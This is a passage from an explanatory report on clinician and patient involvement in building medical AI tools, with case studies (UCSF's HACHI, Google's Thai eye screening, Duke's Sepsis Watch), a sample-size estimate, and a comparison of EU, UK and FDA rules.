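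Three nurses might use the mole tool with 100 patients while a dermatologist also examines every patient. The researchers would record how long each check took, how often the software rejected a photograph, and when and why a nurse disagreed with the advice. A nurse might find that glare from the clinic's lights spoils the photographs. Patients could explain in their own words what they thought the result meant, which would show whether "low risk" had misled them. The team could then change the lighting, the wording or the model before a larger trial.

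Changes to the tool during a study are one reason to keep the first study small. Altering the tool halfway through a large trial that compares two groups makes the result hard to interpret. Vasey and colleagues accept changes in an early study if the researchers make them safely and report them.

The guideline, developed with the help of 151 experts from 18 countries, has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. It treats the clinicians who use a tool as study participants, because their experience can affect the results as much as differences between patients. A comparison group is optional, since a small study can rarely prove that a tool improves care. A small study can't prove that a tool is safe either, because even if none of 100 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%.

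The experts left out whether users can understand how a model reached its answer and how much they trust it. Many people consider both subjects important, but there was no agreed way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues also stress that following the guideline does not make a study good. Researchers can satisfy an item by explaining why they did not do an analysis.

Published studies often omit the information that supervised use of medical AI is supposed to provide. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had planned structured monitoring of harmful events. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether patients did well because the advice was good or because clinicians corrected it.

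### Clinicians who review an AI agent's predictors

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method from researchers at the University of California, San Francisco that builds clinical review into the development of a model. A language model picks out key phrases from patients' notes. A statistical program finds the phrases most closely linked to the outcome, and the language model turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a child lost consciousness. The language model then answers each question for every patient, and the software keeps the questions that most improve the predictions.

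The result is a short list of weighted questions, so people can inspect it easily. After each round, clinicians and data scientists review the questions, the language model's answers and the patients whose outcomes the model got wrong. They then change the instructions or the data and run the process again.

The first test was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. Doctors use such predictions to decide who needs a CT scan, which exposes a child to radiation. The team started with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, from two emergency departments, and limited the model to five questions.

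| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The predictors included "brain bleed" and whether the note mentioned a coma score | Removed children with earlier scan results; required questions about the patient, not the note |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score appeared to raise the risk | Required each predictor to change the risk in the direction the language model expected |
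| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC was 0.93 at the Oakland hospital but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two hospitals equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | Kept this version |

A clinician can spot the flaw in the "brain bleed" question. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from a CT scan, so the model was using the result of the test it was supposed to help them choose. The team investigated and found that many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis. The question about coma scores was flawed because it measured what staff chose to write down, which could vary between hospitals.

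Correcting these faults slightly lowered the AUROC. Anyone choosing the version with the highest score would therefore have kept the uncorrected one, which would have been misleading for children who had not yet had a scan.

The second test was to predict kidney injury after general surgery. The team realised that its initial instructions told the AI to consider only the patient's characteristics, although the type of operation often matters more. Including the operation raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a vague question differently, so the final version gave examples of "high-risk surgery", such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 mL. Its AUROC was 0.73.

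Each round took the team about one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports that the whole process, which often takes months, took less than eight hours.

The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the value of finding the faults. For head injuries, the final AUROC was 0.91, only slightly above the 0.88 of a model built from a single list of suggested factors without later review. The team also adjusted the method after seeing each round's results on held-out patients, which is close to the practice that Berisha and Liss criticise, so the final scores may be too high. The kidney model had a stronger check, on patients from later months. Its AUROC for them rose from 0.61 in the first round to 0.77 in the second but was 0.76 in the third, so the clearer questions did not make it more accurate for those patients.

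All of these tests used past records from one medical centre, and UCSF still plans to test the models in live care. Feng and colleagues list no patients on either team. Parents might have added details that the notes rarely contain, such as how they could tell that a child was not behaving normally.

### Patients who review NHS projects

Patients help review proposals for new projects at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and introduces AI tools in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They sit on its Data Allocation Committee with clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. In an undated guest post for the website Understanding Patient Data, two patient members, Stephen and Clive, and the centre's ethics lead, Robin, describe four years of this work. They have also examined contracts and plans for computer systems, and written guidance for developers.

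To judge whether a developer's earlier consultation with patients was meaningful, Stephen checks that "something has changed after the conversation". In his experience, specific changes come from asking specific questions, since vague consultations produce vague answers. The post gives the example of an imaginary program, "Blerg-bot-24", that decides when patients get their next appointment with a family doctor. Before patients can say how they feel about it, they need to know how it works, whether staff oversee it and why anyone wants it. If they call it a terrible idea, the developer has to decide whether to change the plan or ignore them.

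The post recommends asking who has the final say. A developer who can overrule the patients should tell them so at the start. A project that does not pay for people's time, travel and childcare excludes many of those whose experience differs most from the developer's, so the budget has to include these costs from the beginning.

Patients may also stay silent in a room full of experts. At the centre, patient members meet Robin privately to go through unclear topics and speak frankly. Robin can then raise their concerns at the next executive meeting without naming the patients. According to the post, developers should also remember what they are asking of patients. Clive says that a developer who wants to learn from someone's cancer diagnosis is "taking a piece of you" every time. The post criticises developers who lose contact once they have what they need.

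This account comes from participants and does not name a project that the committee changed or stopped, but a hospital can still apply Stephen's test to its own projects. For each meeting with patients, it can record what they said, what the developer changed as a result, and why the developer rejected any suggestions. If the record shows no changes after several meetings, the patients have probably had little influence on the design.

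## Does early engagement work, and who requires it?

Teams that build clinical AI often consult clinicians late. Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI*, write that 22% of studies involved clinicians throughout development and 82% involved them during deployment. Both figures come from an earlier review and need correcting.

That review, *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022), covered 45 articles published since 2015 that reported what clinicians thought of AI tools. The percentages describe only the 24 articles from teams that had built a working tool.

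| When the team consulted clinicians | Number of teams |
|---|---|
| Three or more times during the design process | 5 |
| Twice | 7 |
| Only after finishing the design | 12 |

The printed percentages are slightly wrong, since five of 24 is 21% and the remaining 19 are 79%. According to the review, those 19 consulted clinicians at "later stages in the design cycle", not in deployment, and many of the tools had never reached a hospital. Nine teams had spoken to users before designing anything, so at least four of the 19 had consulted users early but had not continued.

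The review excluded studies that reported no feedback from clinicians, so the 21% is the share among teams that consulted them. The share among all clinical AI projects is probably lower, although some teams may have consulted clinicians without reporting it. Only seven of the 24 teams treated patients as people with a stake in the design.

Involvement still seems uneven, according to a newer review of 37 studies published up to February 2026, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the studies involved physicians and many involved nurses, but few involved therapists. Only eight described their work as co-design or participatory design, and in several the main form of involvement was an interview, a focus group or a test of a finished screen. In six, clinicians helped choose the variables used to train the model.

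### Gaps in the published guidance

Developers have few instructions for involving clinicians. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for building, testing or reporting on clinical prediction tools. Nine made no recommendation about health professionals. The other 23 mostly described them as future users, whose training and satisfaction matter, and less often as experts who could improve the model.

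Four frameworks recommended clinical input when a team defines the problem, and two suggested that clinicians help choose the model's variables. None recommended involving clinicians in monitoring after release or in preparing the data, although nine gave other advice on data preparation. Leaving clinicians out of data preparation is a serious gap because many of the faults described earlier, such as chest drains in the training images and diagnosis codes added after discharge, enter a model through its data.

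Formal reporting guidelines, the checklists that journals use, contained the least guidance on engagement. Only four called for a description of the health professionals who would use the tool, and none required expert clinical input. Evans and colleagues warn that developers may treat such a checklist as a guide to method and so overlook clinical expertise. Their search ended in September 2024, so newer guidance may have filled some of the gaps.

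### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and, without early treatment, cause blindness. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a model that detected the eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

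In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses would use the system. The team visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched screenings and interviewed staff. A separate study measured the model's accuracy.

The model rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. At first, a rejected image meant an automatic referral to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

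The share of patients affected could be higher than the share of images. If the model rejects 21% of images and each patient needs one image of each eye, the share of patients with at least one rejected image would be between 21%, if both images always fail together, and 38%, if they fail independently (1 − 0.79²). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of rejection rates from 8% to 39% for a Thai study of the technology.

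The model worked as intended when it refused to read poor images, because refusing is safer than guessing. The harm came from what happened after the model rejected an image. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's own account, describes how the team changed the rule so that eye specialists first reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

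Someone who visited the clinics before Google finished the model could have noticed the lighting and the slow internet, and nurses could have explained how far patients had to travel. The developers might then have trained the model on dimmer photographs or arranged the specialist review from the start. But interviews alone could not have predicted the rejection rate, because the model rejected some images that nurses thought they could read. To measure that rate, the team would have had to run the model on photographs from the clinics.

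Accuracy figures would not have revealed these problems. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a prospective study in Thailand's screening programme, reports that the model had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for local specialists, with similar specificity. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the study itself, excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The model could therefore find disease better than specialists and still be a burden to a clinic with a dark room and a poor connection.

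The fieldwork is good evidence that watching people use a tool exposes faults in the care around it. It is weaker evidence for engagement before development, because it began after the model was built. It also included no comparison with clinics where no fieldwork took place, so the benefit of the changes is unknown.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Clinicians at Duke University's health system in North Carolina helped develop a sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, from the beginning. In 2016, the system's leaders formed a team of clinicians, statisticians, data scientists and data engineers to improve the detection and treatment of sepsis, and frontline staff helped design the model, the application and the routine for using it. The tool shows patients' risk to nurses on a rapid response team, who phone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor therefore hears from a colleague who has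 already looked at the case, instead of receiving another automatic alert.

The team's 2020 paper, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, reports that Sepsis Watch entered routine use and that staff were highly engaged. It also reports that the project needed a large investment in building trust, defining roles and training staff. The paper sets out a plan for evaluating the tool but does not show that fewer patients died.

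Comparing Sepsis Watch with the first Epic sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, would not isolate the effect of involving clinicians early. Duke also built its model from its own patients' records and designed a new role for its nurses, and either of these could explain part of any difference in performance.

### No controlled comparison

To measure the effect of early engagement, researchers would need two similar groups of teams to build the same kind of tool, one with early engagement and one without. Neither Tulk Jesso and colleagues nor Rambach and colleagues report such an experiment, and none appears to have been published. The nearest result is from the head-injury project in San Francisco, where the model that clinicians had helped to revise had a slightly higher AUROC than one built without later review. The project compared the models' accuracy on past records,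 so the result does not show whether clinicians' involvement reduced harm to patients.

Most of the evidence comes from development teams describing their own projects. In many of the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, teams reported that users had identified practical needs or made a tool easier to use. In nine, involving users exposed mismatches between the developers' assumptions and how clinicians reason, which the teams then corrected. These results are useful, but many of the studies were small, took place at one site or tested only a prototype. Teams that consulted clinicians and learned nothing may also be less likely to publish.

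Some studies measure trust instead. Banerji and colleagues argue that clinicians often have high confidence in tools they helped develop, citing a system for treating brain injuries. But more trust helps patients only if the tool is right. Clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment already followed biased advice too often, and more confidence in the model would probably have made this worse. A fair test of engagement should therefore count a tool's dangerous errors and how many of them clinicians catch.

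Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 40% of tools built without early engagement reach the clinic with a serious fault, and engagement halves that to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the number of projects in each group would be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

Few organisations could recruit more than 150 development projects. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by planting known faults in a model's data and documents, such as a diagnosis code that arrives too late or a set of images from treated patients. They could then randomly assign groups of engineers to work with or without clinicians, and count the faults each group found. This would show whether clinicians notice faults that engineers miss, but not whether a company would act on them.

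### Objections to early engagement

Clinicians cannot see some failures. Nobody at the Toronto children's hospital would have noticed the difference between two image formats, although it made the kidney model useless. Adversarial patterns are designed to be invisible, and a small loss of calibration appears only in the statistics of many patients. Consultation should therefore not replace stress testing, but clinicians can tell testers which changes to look for. For example, a radiographer who knows that the hospital will replace its scanners next year can suggest testing the model on images from the new ones, so that engineers can measure a failure the radiographer could not have seen.

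A small panel will also often miss patients with uncommon characteristics. If 2% of patients have a certain disability, a randomly chosen panel of ten has an 82% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰). A clinician who has seen 2,000 patients has about an 86% chance of having met someone with a feature that occurs in one patient in 1,000. But the clinician may not know how such a patient copes at home, so the developer should invite people from the groups most likely to have trouble with the tool. Subgroup tests are still necessary, because even a well-chosen panel cannot measure how often a model fails.

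Consultation may be a formality. Rambach and colleagues cite research on tokenism, in which people attend meetings but have little influence, and on developers who use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. The 12 teams that consulted clinicians only after finishing a design had little room to change it. In most of the 37 studies, nobody explicitly discussed fairness or bias with the participants.

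Even advocates of engagement can give patients only a small role. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) proposes a framework for hospitals that build their own AI tools. The workshop organisers counted the professionals who took part as potential patients as well as experts, although two patient organisations also gave feedback. A doctor who might one day be ill is a poor substitute for someone who has lived with the disease for years. As described earlier, the practical remedy is to record what changed after each meeting.

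People who spot a danger may lack the power to stop the project. Tulk Jesso and colleagues found in their own work that clinicians were less likely to be heard in large meetings, particularly with supervisors present. One team in the review by Rambach and colleagues held separate sessions for physicians and nurses to reduce the influence of hierarchy. This may help nurses raise concerns, but it doesn't require anyone to consider them. A hospital can also agree in advance who may pause a project and what evidence would require it to stop.

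The last common objection is that early engagement takes too much time and money. In 16 of the 37 studies, limited time or organisational constraints restricted involvement. Teams responded by shortening sessions, letting staff give feedback between shifts and, in five studies, offering payment or protected working time. Skipping early engagement also has consequences, which may fall on other people. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients and the software wrongly sent 200 of them to another town, with each trip taking half a day, those patients would lose 100 days in total, far more than a few days of nurses' time before launch. A much shorter consultation may be enough for a low-risk tool that drafts appointment letters.

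### Binding rules and advice

Rules for medical AI generally cover testing and risk management in more detail than they cover whom developers should consult. The table separates legal duties from advice.

| Rule or document | Status | Clinician or patient involvement | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI guideline | Advice | Recommends both, from an early stage | Recommends defining, training for and testing real-world variation |
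| Good machine learning practice | Regulators' guidance | Recommends varied expertise throughout; no duty to consult patients | Recommends testing in clinically relevant conditions |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties phased in | Requires human oversight in use; participation in design is voluntary | Requires it for high-risk systems |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | Requires attention to usability, but no general consultation on design | Requires risk management and clinical evaluation |
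| UK AI Airlock | Voluntary testing programme | Creates no general duty | Tests depend on the product |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Mandatory in England for health IT within their scope | Require a clinician to oversee safety; no general duty to involve patients | Require hazard management, but no set robustness test |

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is the guideline that covers early engagement and robustness testing in the most detail. In it, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations. It "highly recommends" involving people from different disciplines throughout a tool's life, even for research prototypes, and names patients and physicians among the users whose needs developers should learn early. It gives the same rating to listing likely variations in the data and testing the model against them. The experts disagreed about requiring systematic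 tests against adversarial attacks, and eventually grouped such attacks with other cybersecurity concerns.

The consortium did not fully follow its own advice on timing. It recruited patient advocates, among others, for the sixth of eight rounds of discussion, when the list already had 30 recommendations. Developers have no legal duty to follow the guideline.

In 2021 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The first recommends using expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life. Others concern representative data, testing under clinical conditions, and how well the clinician and the model perform together. These principles are guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by consulting clinicians late, although Evans and colleagues write that the FDA "require" clinical expertise throughout.

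The EU AI Act does impose duties on AI-enabled medical devices in the EU's class IIa and above, which it classifies as high-risk. As passed in 2024, the Act requires these devices to be accurate and robust, with protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, and to allow human oversight. It mentions involving affected people in design only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the amended timetable rather than the 2024 text.

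Other European laws can give hospital staff more influence over how a hospital introduces a tool. EU workplace safety law requires employers to consult workers on health and safety. In Germany, employee representatives have a right of co-determination when an employer introduces a system that monitors staff behaviour or performance. A sepsis tool that recorded how quickly each nurse answered an alert could fall under that rule. These laws are meant to protect employees, and they give patients no say.

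The UK's medicines and devices regulator launched the AI Airlock in 2024. Companies volunteer products, and the regulator works with them and the NHS to find out what evidence companies should provide for a new kind of AI device. The programme may expose problems early, but a company can sell a device without taking part.

The NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, are stricter. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training, and keep a record of hazards and how it controls them. This guarantees that a clinician examines the risks, but that clinician may never have worked in the clinic that will use the tool. The advice from NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, is looser. Evans and colleagues report that a developer can show either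 that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing, or simply that they support the product's use. A hospital that wants earlier involvement can write it into the purchase contract and require the supplier to show which clinicians and patients it consulted, when, and what it changed as a result.
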